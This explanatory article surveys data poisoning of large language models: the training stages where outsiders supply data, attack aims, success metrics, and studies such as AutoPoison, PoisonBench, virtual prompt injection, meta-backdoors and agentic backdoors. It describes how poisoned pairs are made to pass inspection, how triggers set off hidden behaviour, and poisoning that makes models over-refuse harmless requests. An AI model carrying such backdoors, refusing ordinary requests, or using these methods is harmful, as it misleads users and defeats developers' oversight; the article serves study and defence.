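# Data poisoning of large language models: steering sentiment and inserting code

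## What is data poisoning, and where can it enter a language model's training?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning system in which the attacker adds or alters training data so that the trained system behaves as the attacker wants. In an early demonstration on deep neural networks, in 2017, researchers digitally added stickers to stop signs in the training images, and the trained network then misclassified signs that had a sticker. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) trace the idea from there to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and count 65 papers that present attacks on the training of these models.

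A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In its basic form, training compares the model's predictions on a text with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. This procedure doesn't check whether the text is true or was written in good faith. Developers filter the data beforehand, but any false or malicious text that passes the filter changes the weights in the same way as other text.

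### The stages of training and who supplies the data

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. An example at this stage is a document, such as a news article, a forum thread or a file of source code, and the model practises predicting it token by token. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts that model's training text at more than ten trillion tokens. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), OpenAI's own web crawler, other public datasets and private data from partners. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, also lists Common Crawl, along with datasets from GitHub, where programmers publish code, and Hugging Face, where researchers publish datasets and models. So anyone who can publish a web page or a code repository could contribute to the training data. Filters for quality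 and duplication may remove a particular page, though, and an outsider usually can't find out whether they did.

Instruction tuning teaches a pretrained model, which only continues text, to answer requests. The model trains on pairs, each consisting of a request ("Summarise this letter in two sentences") and a good answer. It still learns by prediction, but now it predicts the answer from the request. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes pretraining data as large in quantity and low in quality, and instruction data as the reverse. Alpaca, a research model from 2023, learned from only 52,000 pairs, all generated by an older OpenAI model. Other developers may pay annotators to write the pairs or download a dataset that someone else has published. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) describes how an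 attacker could exploit either practice, by offering annotation services or by releasing a poisoned dataset and promoting it until a developer adopts it.

In preference tuning, a rater compares two answers to the same request and marks the better one. The developer can then train a second model to predict the raters' choices and reward the language model for answers that score well, or train the language model directly on the marked pairs. The raters are the obvious outside contributors, and NIST points out that developers may deliberately recruit large numbers of them. Users may also contribute. Anthropic may train on chats that people report through the feedback buttons or otherwise allow it to use. OpenAI may train on conversations in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, depending on each user's settings. Neither company specifies which stage of training uses these chats.

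Some developers add another stage, in which the model attempts tasks that a program can check and learns from its successes. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small models through all of these stages and poisoned only the first.

They chose the first because they considered the web open to any attacker, while the data for later stages is usually private and safe. Three years earlier, Yan and colleagues assumed nearly the opposite about instruction data: it is expensive, so developers outsource it or take it from third parties. The companies' disclosures partly support both views. OpenAI has vendors and experienced professionals create data for it. These people are selected and paid, and there are far fewer of them than people who write on the web, but they are still outsiders. Both companies also use public datasets and examples generated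 by other models, and neither states how much of the total came from each source. They published these disclosures because the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to summarize their training content. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which assessed 80 such summaries, reports vague and incomplete information in some of them. Outsiders do seem to supply data to current models, but the disclosures don't show how much they supply at any one stage.

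### How a slanted answer spreads

Suppose someone wants a chatbot to criticize porridge. They write a few hundred ordinary-looking pairs of requests and answers for an instruction tuning set. One request is for a week of winter breakfasts, and the answer is a sensible plan that describes porridge as cheap but gluey. Another is for an explanation of how oats became important in Scottish cooking, and the answer is a decent short history that ends by saying few people enjoy them now. The pairs go into a collection with tens of thousands of legitimate ones.

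During training, each slanted answer shifts the weights to make its own wording more likely. Because the answers share a slant, an adjustment that makes unflattering words more likely whenever porridge comes up improves the predictions on all of them at once, though the model could in principle memorise each answer separately. The general adjustment also affects answers to requests that were never in the data. A user who later asks for a comparison of porridge and muesli gets an answer biased against porridge, while answers to questions about muesli alone, or about train times, change little. The model learns to be negative about porridge from answers that are more negative than the requests called for, so the training set doesn't need to contain an explicit instruction to that effect.

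The same campaign could target other stages of training. A rater in preference tuning could mark the answer that disparages porridge as the better of the two. A web author could publish pages that disparage it and hope a crawler collects them for pretraining. This method is less direct, because a web page isn't an answer to a user's request and much more training follows before the model is released.

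### Three attacks that are easily mistaken for it

Prompt injection also makes a model serve an attacker, but through text the model receives during use. A chatbot gets its operator's instructions, the user's request and any attached document as one run of text. NIST traces many security weaknesses of these systems to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions, because a sentence hidden in a document can then act as a command. If that sentence is deleted, the next request is unaffected, because the model's weights never changed. In data poisoning, the hostile text changed the weights months earlier, during training, so the model can serve the attacker even when the user's input is innocent.

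Yan and colleagues call their attack virtual prompt injection because the poisoned model responds as though its input contained an extra instruction. The attack happens in the training data, but its name makes it easy to confuse with prompt injection. The survey *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as prompt injection, even though the survey's own table lists its method as the poisoning of instruction tuning.

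Data poisoning can be confused with manipulating what a chatbot retrieves. Many chatbots search the web or a document store before they answer, and add what they find to the input. An attacker who plants a page about porridge may therefore slant a chatbot's answers without affecting its training data, but only for as long as the search keeps returning the page. A poisoned model gives slanted answers even with search turned off. The same page can affect both retrieval and training if a chatbot retrieves it this week and a crawler collects it for next year's model, so a single slanted answer does not reveal which one caused it. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, defines poisoning more broadly and includes tampering with embedding data, the numerical form of text that many search systems use. Here, the term covers only data that trains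 the model.

In model poisoning, the attacker also controls the training procedure and releases a finished model, for instance by uploading it to a public repository. OWASP groups this with data poisoning, but Fendley and colleagues separate the two, which is more useful for weighing evidence. An attacker who runs the training can change its objective, decide how long it lasts and test the result before release. An annotator or a web author can do none of this, so a successful model poisoning attack is little evidence of what they could achieve. The distinction is somewhat less clear in practice because, as Fendley and colleagues observe, many papers on data poisoning assume that the attacker knows how the victim will train. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, assume that the attacker does not know the model's design, the clean data or the format of later conversations.

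### The vocabulary and the measures

The *trigger* is the condition under which a poisoned model behaves as the attacker intended. It can be an odd string of characters that somebody has to place in the input, or a subject that ordinary users raise themselves, like porridge. The *payload* is the output or action the attacker wants, here the unkind remark. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present. Yan and colleagues also use the word when the trigger is a topic, and concede that this usage is loose.

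The *poison rate* is the share of the training data that is poisoned. In their main experiments Yan and colleagues replaced 520 of Alpaca's 52,000 pairs with poisoned ones:

poison rate = 520 ÷ 52,000 = 1%

Poisoning rates from different experiments are hard to compare when they use different units. Yan and colleagues counted pairs, while Hu and colleagues count tokens. The rate of 0.1% in Hu and colleagues' experiment is a tenth of Yan and colleagues' rate, but it is a share of 100 billion tokens, which amounts to about 100 million poisoned tokens.

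The *attack success rate* is the share of test cases meeting the trigger in which the payload appears. One of the attacks on Alpaca aimed at negative answers about Joe Biden. The test set held 200 new requests on that subject, chosen so that their wording did not overlap too closely with the training requests, and 89 of the answers came out negative:

attack success rate = 89 ÷ 200 = 44.5%

The 44.5% figure needs to be compared with the rate for an unpoisoned model, which may also give some negative answers. Here the unpoisoned model gave none, so practically all of the 44.5% is due to the attack. A second comparison model, trained on the same kind of Biden requests but with straightforward answers, was negative in 0.5% of cases, which suggests that the cause was the slant in the answers and not the extra material about Biden. On abortion, the poisoned model gave negative answers in 32.0%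 of cases, compared with 10.0% for the unpoisoned model. The most misleading figure is the 93.0% reached in the attempt to make answers about Biden positive, because the unpoisoned model already scored 82.5%.

Success rates are also imprecise and hard to compare across papers. With only 200 requests, a different sample could move a figure like 44.5% by about seven points in either direction, and another language model, ChatGPT, classified the responses as positive, neutral or negative. Papers also define success differently. Hu and colleagues sample 32 attempts for every test prompt and count the prompt as a success if even one attempt contains the payload, reasoning that an attacker gets many chances and needs only one to work. That is defensible for their purpose, but a payload that appeared in just 2% of independent attempts would score about 48% on this measure, so such scores are not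 comparable with the 44.5% for Alpaca.

Finally, the *false-trigger rate* is the share of test cases without the trigger in which the payload appears anyway. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed needs this rate to be low. Yan and colleagues also trained Alpaca to add a harmless marker line to Python programs. The line appeared in 39.6% of answers to Python problems and 3.0% of answers about Java, so the behaviour spread slightly beyond Python. The models that Hu and colleagues poisoned had a lower false-trigger rate, producing the payload in at most 0.06% of samples when the trigger was removed from the test tasks. Clean models never produced it, with or without the trigger.

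## What can an attacker aim for?

A developer can teach a model almost any behaviour that examples can demonstrate, and an attacker who supplies some of the training examples has much the same freedom. Ten aims recur in the research, ranging from damage that anyone would notice within a minute to damage that the victim may never see.

### From gibberish to hidden commands

The easiest attack to notice is one that makes the model answer in gibberish. This would suit a competitor or anyone else who wants the product to fail. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) report in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* that Zhang and colleagues (2025) achieved this by poisoning 0.001% of a model's pretraining data, which would be one million tokens in a set of 100 billion. A developer who ran even a few tests would probably find the damage before release,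 unless the gibberish appeared only in response to a trigger.

A model that refuses harmless requests also annoys people immediately, but they may blame the developer for being overcautious. Competitors would gain here too, because frustrated users can switch to another product.

Many companies use language models to sort text, for instance to filter spam or mark reviews as positive or negative. An attacker who can cause wrong labels could get spam past the filter, and the company would notice only if somebody compared the labels with the texts. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) showed that poisoning can make models perform poorly when they classify, summarise, edit or translate any text that mentions a chosen name.

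An attacker can promote a brand by making the model name the company in its answers. The company gains publicity, and users who see its name have little reason to suspect an attack. In a variant, the model inserts a web link to bring visitors to the attacker's site.

False beliefs are harder to notice, because people tend to ask about things they don't already know. Abbas and colleagues give the example of a medical model that presents a worthless compound as a cure for cancer, which would make money for whoever sells the compound.

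Sentiment steering doesn't require false statements. A hostile answer about porridge can be unbalanced even if every sentence in it is defensible. A political campaign could steer sentiment against an opponent, or a company against a rival. Fendley and colleagues credit Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov with an early version, in which models added a chosen slant, or "spin", to summaries and translations.

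With the remaining aims, an ordinary user may notice nothing. Removing safety refusals helps people who want assistance with something dangerous, such as a weapon, while the model looks normal to everyone else. Leaking private data harms the people whose data the developer collected, who may never have used the model. A thief or a blackmailer could use the leaked data. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu et al., 2023) cites an attack of this kind on language models by Tramèr and colleagues.

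Insecure code can still work, so a programmer may well accept it. An intruder who knows about the flaw can later use it to break into the finished software. An intruder could also make the model produce commands that other software executes. If the software runs them automatically, the harm is done before anybody reads them.

### Matching a string or judging a property

Fendley and colleagues divide these aims into two kinds of task. A *concrete task* is a fixed operation on the output, such as inserting a certain word or replacing the correct label with another. A *meta-task* is a property the output should have, such as containing an insult. Researchers can check a concrete task by comparing strings. To check a meta-task, they need something to read and rate the output, usually a second model.

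In simplified form, the two checks on an output *y* are:

concrete task: success = 1 if *y* contains the attacker's string or label, otherwise 0

meta-task: success = φ(*y*), a rating between 0 and 1

For a meta-task, the attack success rate depends on whether the researchers average the ratings or count those above a threshold. Suppose a classifier rates the hostility of four answers about porridge at 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0. The success rate is 45% if the researchers average the ratings, 50% if they count answers above 0.5, and 25% if they count answers above 0.8. Researchers have fewer such choices to make when they use string matching.

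| Aim | How to measure success | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| Useless output | How improbable a second model finds the text | Meta-task |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Share of harmless requests that the model refuses | Meta-task |
| Wrong labels | Share of test texts that receive a wrong label, or the attacker's label | Concrete task |
| Promotion of a brand | Share of answers that contain the name | Concrete task |
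| False beliefs | Share of questions to which the model gives the false answer | Concrete task with fixed options, meta-task with free answers |
| Sentiment steering | Share of answers that a classifier rates as positive or negative | Meta-task |
| Removal of safety refusals | Share of harmful requests that the model fulfils | Meta-task |
| Leaking of private data | Share of secret records that the model reproduces exactly | Concrete task |
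| Insecure code | Share of programs with the attacker's line, or with a certain type of flaw | Concrete task for a fixed line, meta-task for a type of flaw |
| Commands that software executes | Share of outputs that contain the attacker's command | Concrete task |

Some aims can be either concrete tasks or meta-tasks, depending on the payload. A company that wants its name in as many answers as possible has a concrete task, but wanting praise makes it a meta-task, because somebody has to judge whether each mention is flattering. Meta-tasks also let the wording vary between poisoned examples, so developers may have no repeated string to search for.

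### AutoPoison

In 2023 Shu and colleagues used a method they called AutoPoison to test whether poisoning could make a model promote a brand or refuse harmless requests. They wanted poisoned instruction pairs that a human inspector would accept. Pasting a brand name into existing answers produces clumsy text, so they had a helper model write the answers.

The attacker takes an ordinary request from a public dataset and sends it to the helper model with an added instruction, either to mention the brand in the answer or to explain why it can't answer. The attacker then pairs the helper's answer with the original request, without the added instruction, so an inspector sees only a normal question and a fluent reply. The helper was OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, but a smaller open model, Llama-2-chat-13B, worked about as well.

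Shu and colleagues compared the fluency of the poisoned answers using perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts the text better. The original answers scored 3.90, the helper's brand answers 4.86, and answers with the brand pasted in at a random point 7.38. The helper's refusals scored 3.68, so by this measure they were slightly more fluent than the originals.

The researchers poisoned 1% to 10% of the 52,000 training pairs, or 520 to 5,200 pairs. They trained three sizes of OPT, a family of open models from 2022, with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion weights. Then they gave each model about 15,000 new requests and counted the answers that mentioned McDonald's, the brand they had chosen. They used no trigger, so the brand could appear in answers on any topic.

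The share of answers that mentioned the brand rose with the poison rate, and larger OPT models were more susceptible. Size wasn't the only factor, since Llama-2-7B, a newer model about as large as the biggest OPT model tested, was more resistant at poison rates up to 5%. Of the names and links Shu and colleagues tried, an invented brand had the strongest effect. The models also learned to reproduce a web link exactly and present it as a helpful video or recipe.

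Mentioning a brand doesn't always promote it, though. One poisoned model's answer to a request for an unpopular opinion was that McDonald's is a terrible fast food chain. String matching counts this as a success. Another answer put McDonald's first in a list of famous Swedish companies, an error that many users would spot.

Shu and colleagues call the other aim over-refusal. To measure it, they used GPT-3.5-turbo to judge whether an answer was a refusal that gave a reason. When asked which US state is the largest, for example, a poisoned model replied that it had no internet access. The 1.3-billion-weight model learned this behaviour fastest, so this effect didn't simply grow with model size. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on one fixed, polite refusal. Those models produced fewer refusals with reasons as the poison rate rose, because the fixed refusal contained no specific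 reason to learn.

Shu and colleagues also argue that the attack is hard to notice because the models' general quality hardly changed. The fluency results support this, since the perplexity of the largest model's answers rose only from 2.55 to 2.78 when 10% of the data was poisoned to promote the brand. Their results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, are much weaker evidence. The clean 1.3-billion-weight model scored 25.4%, and guessing would score about 25% because each question has four options, so poisoning could hardly have lowered the score.

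*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) used the same brand and the same count, but tested a model poisoning attack. The attacker releases a finished model that behaves normally until a user quantizes it, or rounds its weights to save memory. On 1,500 test requests, the brand appeared in almost no answers before quantization and in up to 74.7% afterwards. Like other model poisoning results, this figure is weak evidence of what attackers could achieve if they can only supply data.

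### PoisonBench

Attackers can also target preference tuning, which AutoPoison did not. Abbas and colleagues describe one such attack, in which Wang and colleagues (2024) reversed some of the raters' choices and got a model to write longer answers.

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) is a broader comparison of 21 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. It tests two aims. In *content injection*, the attacker wants the model to mention a chosen target (Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration). In *alignment deterioration*, the attacker wants the model's answers to get worse in one respect: helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty or how well it follows instructions.

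For content injection, Fu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini lightly rewrite the preferred answer in 3% of the pairs in a public Anthropic dataset to include the target. For alignment deterioration, they swapped the labels in 5% of another dataset, so that the less helpful answer, for example, counted as the better one. They favoured pairs of similar overall quality because a swap is harder to notice in them. In both attacks, they added the same short, everyday question to the end of each poisoned request as a trigger.

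Their measure of success subtracts the behaviour of a clean model:

attack success = frequency of the target with the trigger − frequency in a clean model

On this measure, the 93.0% for positive answers about Biden would shrink to 10.5 points.

Average success for content injection ranged from 0.7 points for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9 for Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were not consistently safer or more vulnerable. In the Qwen-2.5 family, success rose from 8.0 points in the smallest model to 78.3 in the largest, with a dip in between. In the Llama-2 family, it fell from 66.9 points at 7 billion weights to 12.0 at 13 billion. Without the trigger, most models mentioned the targets about as often as clean models did. The clearest exception was Llama-2-13B, whose rate of mentioning Starbucks differed from the clean model's by 16 points.

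Scores varied widely around these averages, depending on the target. On Llama-2-7B, the attack scored 95.9 points for Trump and 4.3 for Tesla. The choice of trigger mattered as much. Fu and colleagues tried eight triggers for the Tesla attack on Llama-3-8B, and scores ranged from 5.1 to 96.6 points. Triggers that fitted badly with the surrounding text tended to work best. A low score in the main comparison may therefore mean only that the trigger suited the model poorly, so it would be risky to call the model resistant.

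The results for alignment deterioration were more even. A reward model, a model trained to score answers, rated helpfulness 21 to 58 points lower when the trigger was present. Honesty fell by less than 12 points in every model, and truthfulness by less than 20. In a separate test on Llama-2-7B, the average drop was 30.0 points with direct preference optimization, the training method used in the main experiments, and 22.7 with a variant called IPO.

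Fu and colleagues also varied the poison rate for content injection from 0.01% to 5%. They fitted a curve in which each equal increase in the rate multiplies the frequency of the target by the same factor, and concluded that even a little poisoned data can change a model dramatically. But such a curve is nearly flat at low rates. If the logarithm in their formula is the natural one, the fit for Tesla in Qwen-1.5-14B predicts a mention in about 0.3% of answers at a poison rate of 1%. At 3% it predicts about 6%, whereas the main experiment measured 65 points. The formula is at best a rough description, and it doesn't show that tiny amounts of poisoned data are enough.

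### When the answer still looks good

Forcing a brand or a politician into every answer can make the answers worse, because most requests have nothing to do with either. Fu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare the models' triggered answers with the preferred answers in the original dataset. The clean Qwen-1.5-14B won 58% of these comparisons on helpfulness, while the version poisoned to mention Trump won 26%. Phi-2, a smaller model, lost nothing on helpfulness, but it had hardly learned to mention the targets.

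Sentiment steering and code injection can largely avoid this drawback. A critical assessment of a politician may be as informative and well written as a favourable one, and a program can still work with one extra line in it. In both cases the answer does what the user asked, so neither a fluency score nor a quick look is likely to reveal the payload.

The harm from steering sentiment or inserting code also falls on ordinary users. When an attacker removes safety refusals, the person who makes the dangerous request gets what they wanted and somebody else suffers. Other attacks do harm ordinary users, but openly, for example by insulting them, so they know that something is wrong with the model. Abbas and colleagues paired requests in African American Vernacular English with toxic answers that reflected racial stereotypes. At a poison rate of 1%, a small Llama model's answers to requests in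 that dialect became markedly more toxic, while its answers to the same requests in standard English changed little.

A poisoned model can give a user a slanted but helpful comparison of two candidates, or a working program with a hidden flaw. The user usually has no answer from an unpoisoned model to check it against, and may vote based on the comparison or install the program on a company's servers. The user can also trigger the behaviour just by asking about the candidate or requesting the code, so the attacker doesn't need access to the conversation.

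## How do these aims differ from a backdoor?

Researchers disagree about whether an attack counts as a backdoor if ordinary users can set it off with an ordinary question. This is partly because "backdoor" describes when a poisoned model misbehaves (only when a trigger is present), while "sentiment steering" and "code injection" describe what the attacker wants the model to do. An attacker can pursue either aim with a trigger, and some attackers may not use one.

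### Trigger map, payload map and poison rate

Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, a paper on backdoors in coding agents, summarise the conventional definition as a triple ⟨τ, π, ρ⟩. The trigger map τ turns an ordinary input *x* into an input that contains the trigger. The payload map π turns the proper output *y* into the one the attacker wants. The poison rate ρ sets the size of the attack. From a clean dataset *D*, the attacker picks a subset *S* that makes up a share ρ of the pairs, and produces a poisoned copy of each:

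*D*ₚ = { (τ(*x*), π(*y*)) : (*x*, *y*) ∈ *S* }

The model then trains on *D* and *D*ₚ together. Suppose *D* holds 50,000 pairs of requests and answers, and ρ is 1%. The attacker copies 500 pairs, adds the same odd string to each copied request and replaces each copied answer with an insult. The 500 originals stay in the data, so each of these requests appears once with a proper answer and once with the string and an insult. The string is the only difference between the two requests, so the model learns to react to it.

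Syros and colleagues call the attack successful if it meets two conditions. Here *f* is the model, θ₀ stands for its weights before the attack and θ* for its weights afterwards:

*f*(*x*; θ*) ≈ *f*(*x*; θ₀) for inputs without the trigger

*f*(τ(*x*); θ*) = π(*y*) for inputs with the trigger

The false-trigger rate measures violations of the first condition, and the attack success rate measures how often the second holds. Neither condition restricts what π produces, so the definition does not specify the attacker's aim. The output could be an insult, a wrong label, an extra line in a program or, as in the experiments of Syros and colleagues, a command that other software executes.

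This definition still fits sentiment steering poorly. The payload map requires that the attacker can specify the desired output for every input, and the trigger map requires that somebody changes the input. Two groups have proposed more general definitions that drop one or both of these requirements.

### The meta-backdoor

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, worked with models that summarise, translate or continue a text. Earlier backdoors in such models forced predetermined text into the output. This makes poor propaganda, because the same words would appear in the summary of every article that contained the trigger, regardless of topic. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wanted summaries that suited the article and also favoured the attacker. This is possible because an article has many acceptable summaries, and some are more flattering than others.

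In their notation, the main task *t*: 𝒳 → 𝒴 maps inputs to proper outputs, for instance articles to summaries. A conventional backdoor adds a second task, *t**: 𝒳* → 𝒴*, which maps inputs with the trigger to outputs that the attacker has fixed in advance. A *meta-backdoor* replaces the fixed outputs with a predicate, or yes-or-no test:

*t**ₘₑₜₐ : 𝒴 → {0, 1}

The predicate equals 1 if an output serves the attacker's purpose, for example by being positive, and 0 if it doesn't. When the trigger is present, the model's output has to both perform the main task and satisfy the predicate. Fendley and colleagues took their idea of a meta-task from this work, but they allow ratings between 0 and 1.

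Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used a second model, such as a sentiment classifier, to compute the predicate. During training, they fed the summariser's word probabilities into the classifier and adjusted the summariser's weights until the classifier tended to output the label they wanted. This is model poisoning, but they also describe a method for an attacker who can only supply data. The attacker generates summaries with the slanted model, discards those that score badly on accuracy or slant, and puts the rest into a dataset for the victim to train on.

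In the main summarisation test, the classifier rated 65.3% of the slanted model's summaries as positive when the trigger name was present, compared with 41.2% for the original model. The summaries' ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many words they share with a human-written summary, fell only from 41.7 to 40.2.

That small drop is weaker evidence than it seems that the model still performed its main task, because a slanted summary can score higher than the original model's. For a test article about a lion that had escaped from a park in South Africa, the original model's summary scored 47.6 on ROUGE. A version slanted towards disaster, in which the lion wrecked a tourist's life, scored 50.0, and one that called the lion lazy scored 56.2. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge that ROUGE doesn't measure truthfulness. They also consider an output useful as propaganda if it is plausible in context,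 even when it is false. So a meta-backdoor may preserve the standard scores and still mislead readers about the facts.

### The virtual prompt

Yan and colleagues describe the payload as an instruction. Their *trigger scenario* 𝒳ₜ is the set of all requests that share some property, such as discussing porridge. The *virtual prompt* *p* is a sentence such as "Describe porridge negatively." The poisoned model *M* should then behave as follows, where ⊕ means joining two texts:

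*M*(*x*) = response to *x* ⊕ *p*, if *x* ∈ 𝒳ₜ

*M*(*x*) = response to *x*, otherwise

A user who asks how to make porridge gets the answer that a normal model would give to "How do I make porridge? Describe porridge negatively."

This definition has no trigger map, because the request goes into the model unaltered. The attacker also doesn't have to work out a payload for each request, because a helper model can answer *x* ⊕ *p*, as in Shu and colleagues' AutoPoison.

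The definition also covers any aim that can be written as an instruction, so a virtual prompt is not necessarily malicious. Yan and colleagues used virtual prompts to slant answers and to insert an extra line of code, but also, more helpfully, to make a model reason step by step on reasoning tasks.

A drawback of trigger scenarios is their vague boundaries. A request either contains a certain string or it doesn't, but people could disagree about whether a recipe for oat biscuits counts as discussing porridge. Since nobody can list every request in 𝒳ₜ, the attacker describes the set in words, and the model generalises from the examples. This also makes false triggers harder to measure. Researchers can delete an inserted trigger and run the same request again, whereas deleting porridge from a question about porridge produces a different question. Yan and colleagues therefore wrote what they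 call contrast instructions, which are requests of the same type about a different topic.

### The identity trigger

Fendley and colleagues found a way to fit attacks that leave the input alone into the conventional notation. They let the trigger map be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, and call this an *identity trigger*:

τ(*x*) = *x*, so *D*ₚ = { (*x*, π(*y*)) : (*x*, *y*) ∈ *S* }

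The attacker changes only the answers, so no string marks the poisoned pairs. An attacker who uses an odd string can pick *S* at random, but without one the attacker has to select pairs by their content. Fendley and colleagues distinguish selection by keyword, such as every request that contains a certain name, from selection by a broader property, such as every request that discusses politics. The attacker then expects the model to produce the payload on new requests of the same kind. An attacker can also alter the inputs during training and leave them unaltered afterwards, since the definition doesn't require the same trigger map at both times.

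If τ(*x*) = *x*, though, the two conditions for success conflict, because they require the model to answer the same request both as it did before the attack and as the attacker wants. They are compatible only if the first condition excludes requests in the trigger scenario, as it does in Yan and colleagues' formula. Similarly, if the originals of the poisoned pairs stay in the dataset, the model is trained on both an honest and a slanted answer to the same request. Yan and colleagues avoided this by replacing randomly chosen clean pairs with poisoned pairs built from new requests about the topic.

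The term "identity trigger" means that nobody alters the input. It doesn't specify whether the behaviour depends on the input's subject, so it isn't the same as having no trigger. In AutoPoison, the requests were unaltered and the brand could appear in answers on any subject. An attack that targets porridge also leaves the input unaltered, but its effect is conditional, because answers about train times stay normal.

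### Three proposed differences

Sentiment steering seems different from the common picture of a backdoor as a secret key that only the attacker holds, because any user can set it off. Yan and colleagues emphasise this when they compare their attack, which affects people who ask innocent questions, with jailbreaking, which needs a user with bad intentions who deliberately gets a model to break its rules.

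This difference doesn't work as a definition of a backdoor. Hu and colleagues trained agents to run the same malicious command in response to two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that the attacker must plant where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which a victim could supply by asking for help with their own files. Hu and colleagues call both attacks backdoors, and consider the file path more dangerous because the attacker doesn't have to do anything once the model is in use. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov likewise use the term "semantic backdoor" for a trigger that appears in news articles the attacker didn't help write.

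Sentiment steering can also rely on a trigger inserted into the request. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained some models to become negative about any subject when the request contained a fixed word, and others to become negative whenever a named person came up. The fixed word was a common informal one, so users might set off even that attack by accident. Whether the attacker or an ordinary user activates the behaviour therefore depends on the trigger the attacker chose, even when the aim is the same.

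Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose a second difference, in the output. They argue that a model with a conventional backdoor always contradicts the original model on inputs with the trigger, whereas a slanted summary can be as valid as a neutral one. They are right about classification. If a trigger makes a model label a hostile review as positive, the label is wrong, because a single label cannot be slanted and still be correct.

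Code and commands don't fit this division so neatly. Yan and colleagues poisoned Alpaca to add a predetermined payload, a single line, to Python programs, but the extra line did not stop the programs from working. The poisoned model solved 12.8% of the test problems, and the clean one solved 9.8%. Syros and colleagues distinguish two types of malicious command that an agent could run. A *truncating* payload ends the user's task, for instance by deleting the files it depends on. An *interleaving* payload runs alongside the task, which the agent then completes as requested. An attacker can make an inserted trigger activate either type, so a backdoor doesn't have to spoil the answer.

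Slanting a model's answers can also make them worse. GPT-4 rated the clean Alpaca model's answers about Joe Biden at 7.3 out of 10 on average, and the negatively steered model's answers at 5.3. Yan and colleagues note that some questions have one factual answer, such as which president Biden served under as vice president. A model can hardly answer such a question negatively without answering it worse. This matches Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's observation that slant is possible only where several outputs are valid. Whether an output is wrong or merely slanted therefore depends mostly on the question and the payload.

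The presence of a trigger better distinguishes backdoors from other poisoning. A model that misbehaves on every input doesn't have a backdoor, because its behaviour doesn't depend on a trigger. AutoPoison uses no trigger, so Yan and colleagues classify it as "indiscriminate" poisoning.

They also tried AutoPoison's method on their own aims, using the same hidden instructions and the same number of poisoned pairs but attaching the instructions to random requests. The resulting model was negative about Biden in 10.5% of answers, compared with 44.5% for their own attack. It never inserted the line of code, while their own attack did so 39.6% of the time. Their attack did better because it used relevant requests, so the result doesn't show that triggers make attacks stronger. An instruction to disparage Biden has little effect on the answer to a question about baking, so most of the random pairs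 probably taught the model nothing about him.

Even this distinction blurs when the aim concerns a single topic. A model can disparage porridge only in answers that mention it, so porridge is both the target of the attack and the condition for it. The behaviour is therefore absent from most conversations, whether or not the attacker wants to hide it. Code injection has a similar built-in condition, because a model can add a line to a program only when it writes one. The condition and the aim are easier to separate when the attacker inserts a trigger, as in PoisonBench, where an everyday question at the end of any request could make a model mention Tesla.

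The following combinations show how freely researchers have varied the two.

| Trigger | Sentiment or promotion | Code | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shu and colleagues: a brand name in answers on any subject | Yan and colleagues, with AutoPoison's method: an extra line of code, which never appeared | – |
| Semantic | Yan and colleagues: a topic such as abortion; Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov: a name in the text (mainly model poisoning); Hughes and colleagues: a named person | Yan and colleagues: any request for Python code | Hu and colleagues: a type of file path in the user's request |
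| Inserted | Hughes and colleagues: a fixed word that makes answers negative; Fu and colleagues: a question that brings up a brand, a politician or immigration | – | Hu and colleagues: a rare string that the attacker plants; Syros and colleagues: a string in the output of a tool (model poisoning) |

A dash means only that these groups didn't test the combination, and others may have. The file path in Hu and colleagues' experiment is a borderline case because it is a piece of text rather than a topic, but it belongs with the semantic triggers because people come across it in normal work. The attack also worked with paths that the poisoned documents had never mentioned, so the model had learned a category and not just a list of strings.

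### The dispute over names

Yan and colleagues use the word "Backdooring" in their paper's title, but in a footnote they call this usage loose and give "targeted poisoning attacks" as the more rigorous name. They later explain that their trigger is part of the core meaning of the input. They take the stricter term from *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) that sorts data poisoning into three categories. *Indiscriminate* poisoning increases a model's errors in general. *Targeted* poisoning causes errors on a specific set of clean (untampered) inputs. *Backdoor* poisoning causes errors on inputs that contain a specific pattern, which the attacker also put into the training data.

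By these definitions, a slanted answer to an innocent question about Biden results from targeted poisoning, since nobody tampered with the question. But this case doesn't fit the category well. NIST, which modelled its own classification on this survey, describes targeted poisoning as changing predictions on a small number of samples that the attacker selects. The number of possible requests about Biden is unlimited, and the attacker has never seen most of them. Cinà and colleagues wrote mainly about image classifiers, where it is easier to tell whether somebody has added a pattern, but their list of attack strategies includes a "semantical trigger" as well as the more obvious patch on an image.

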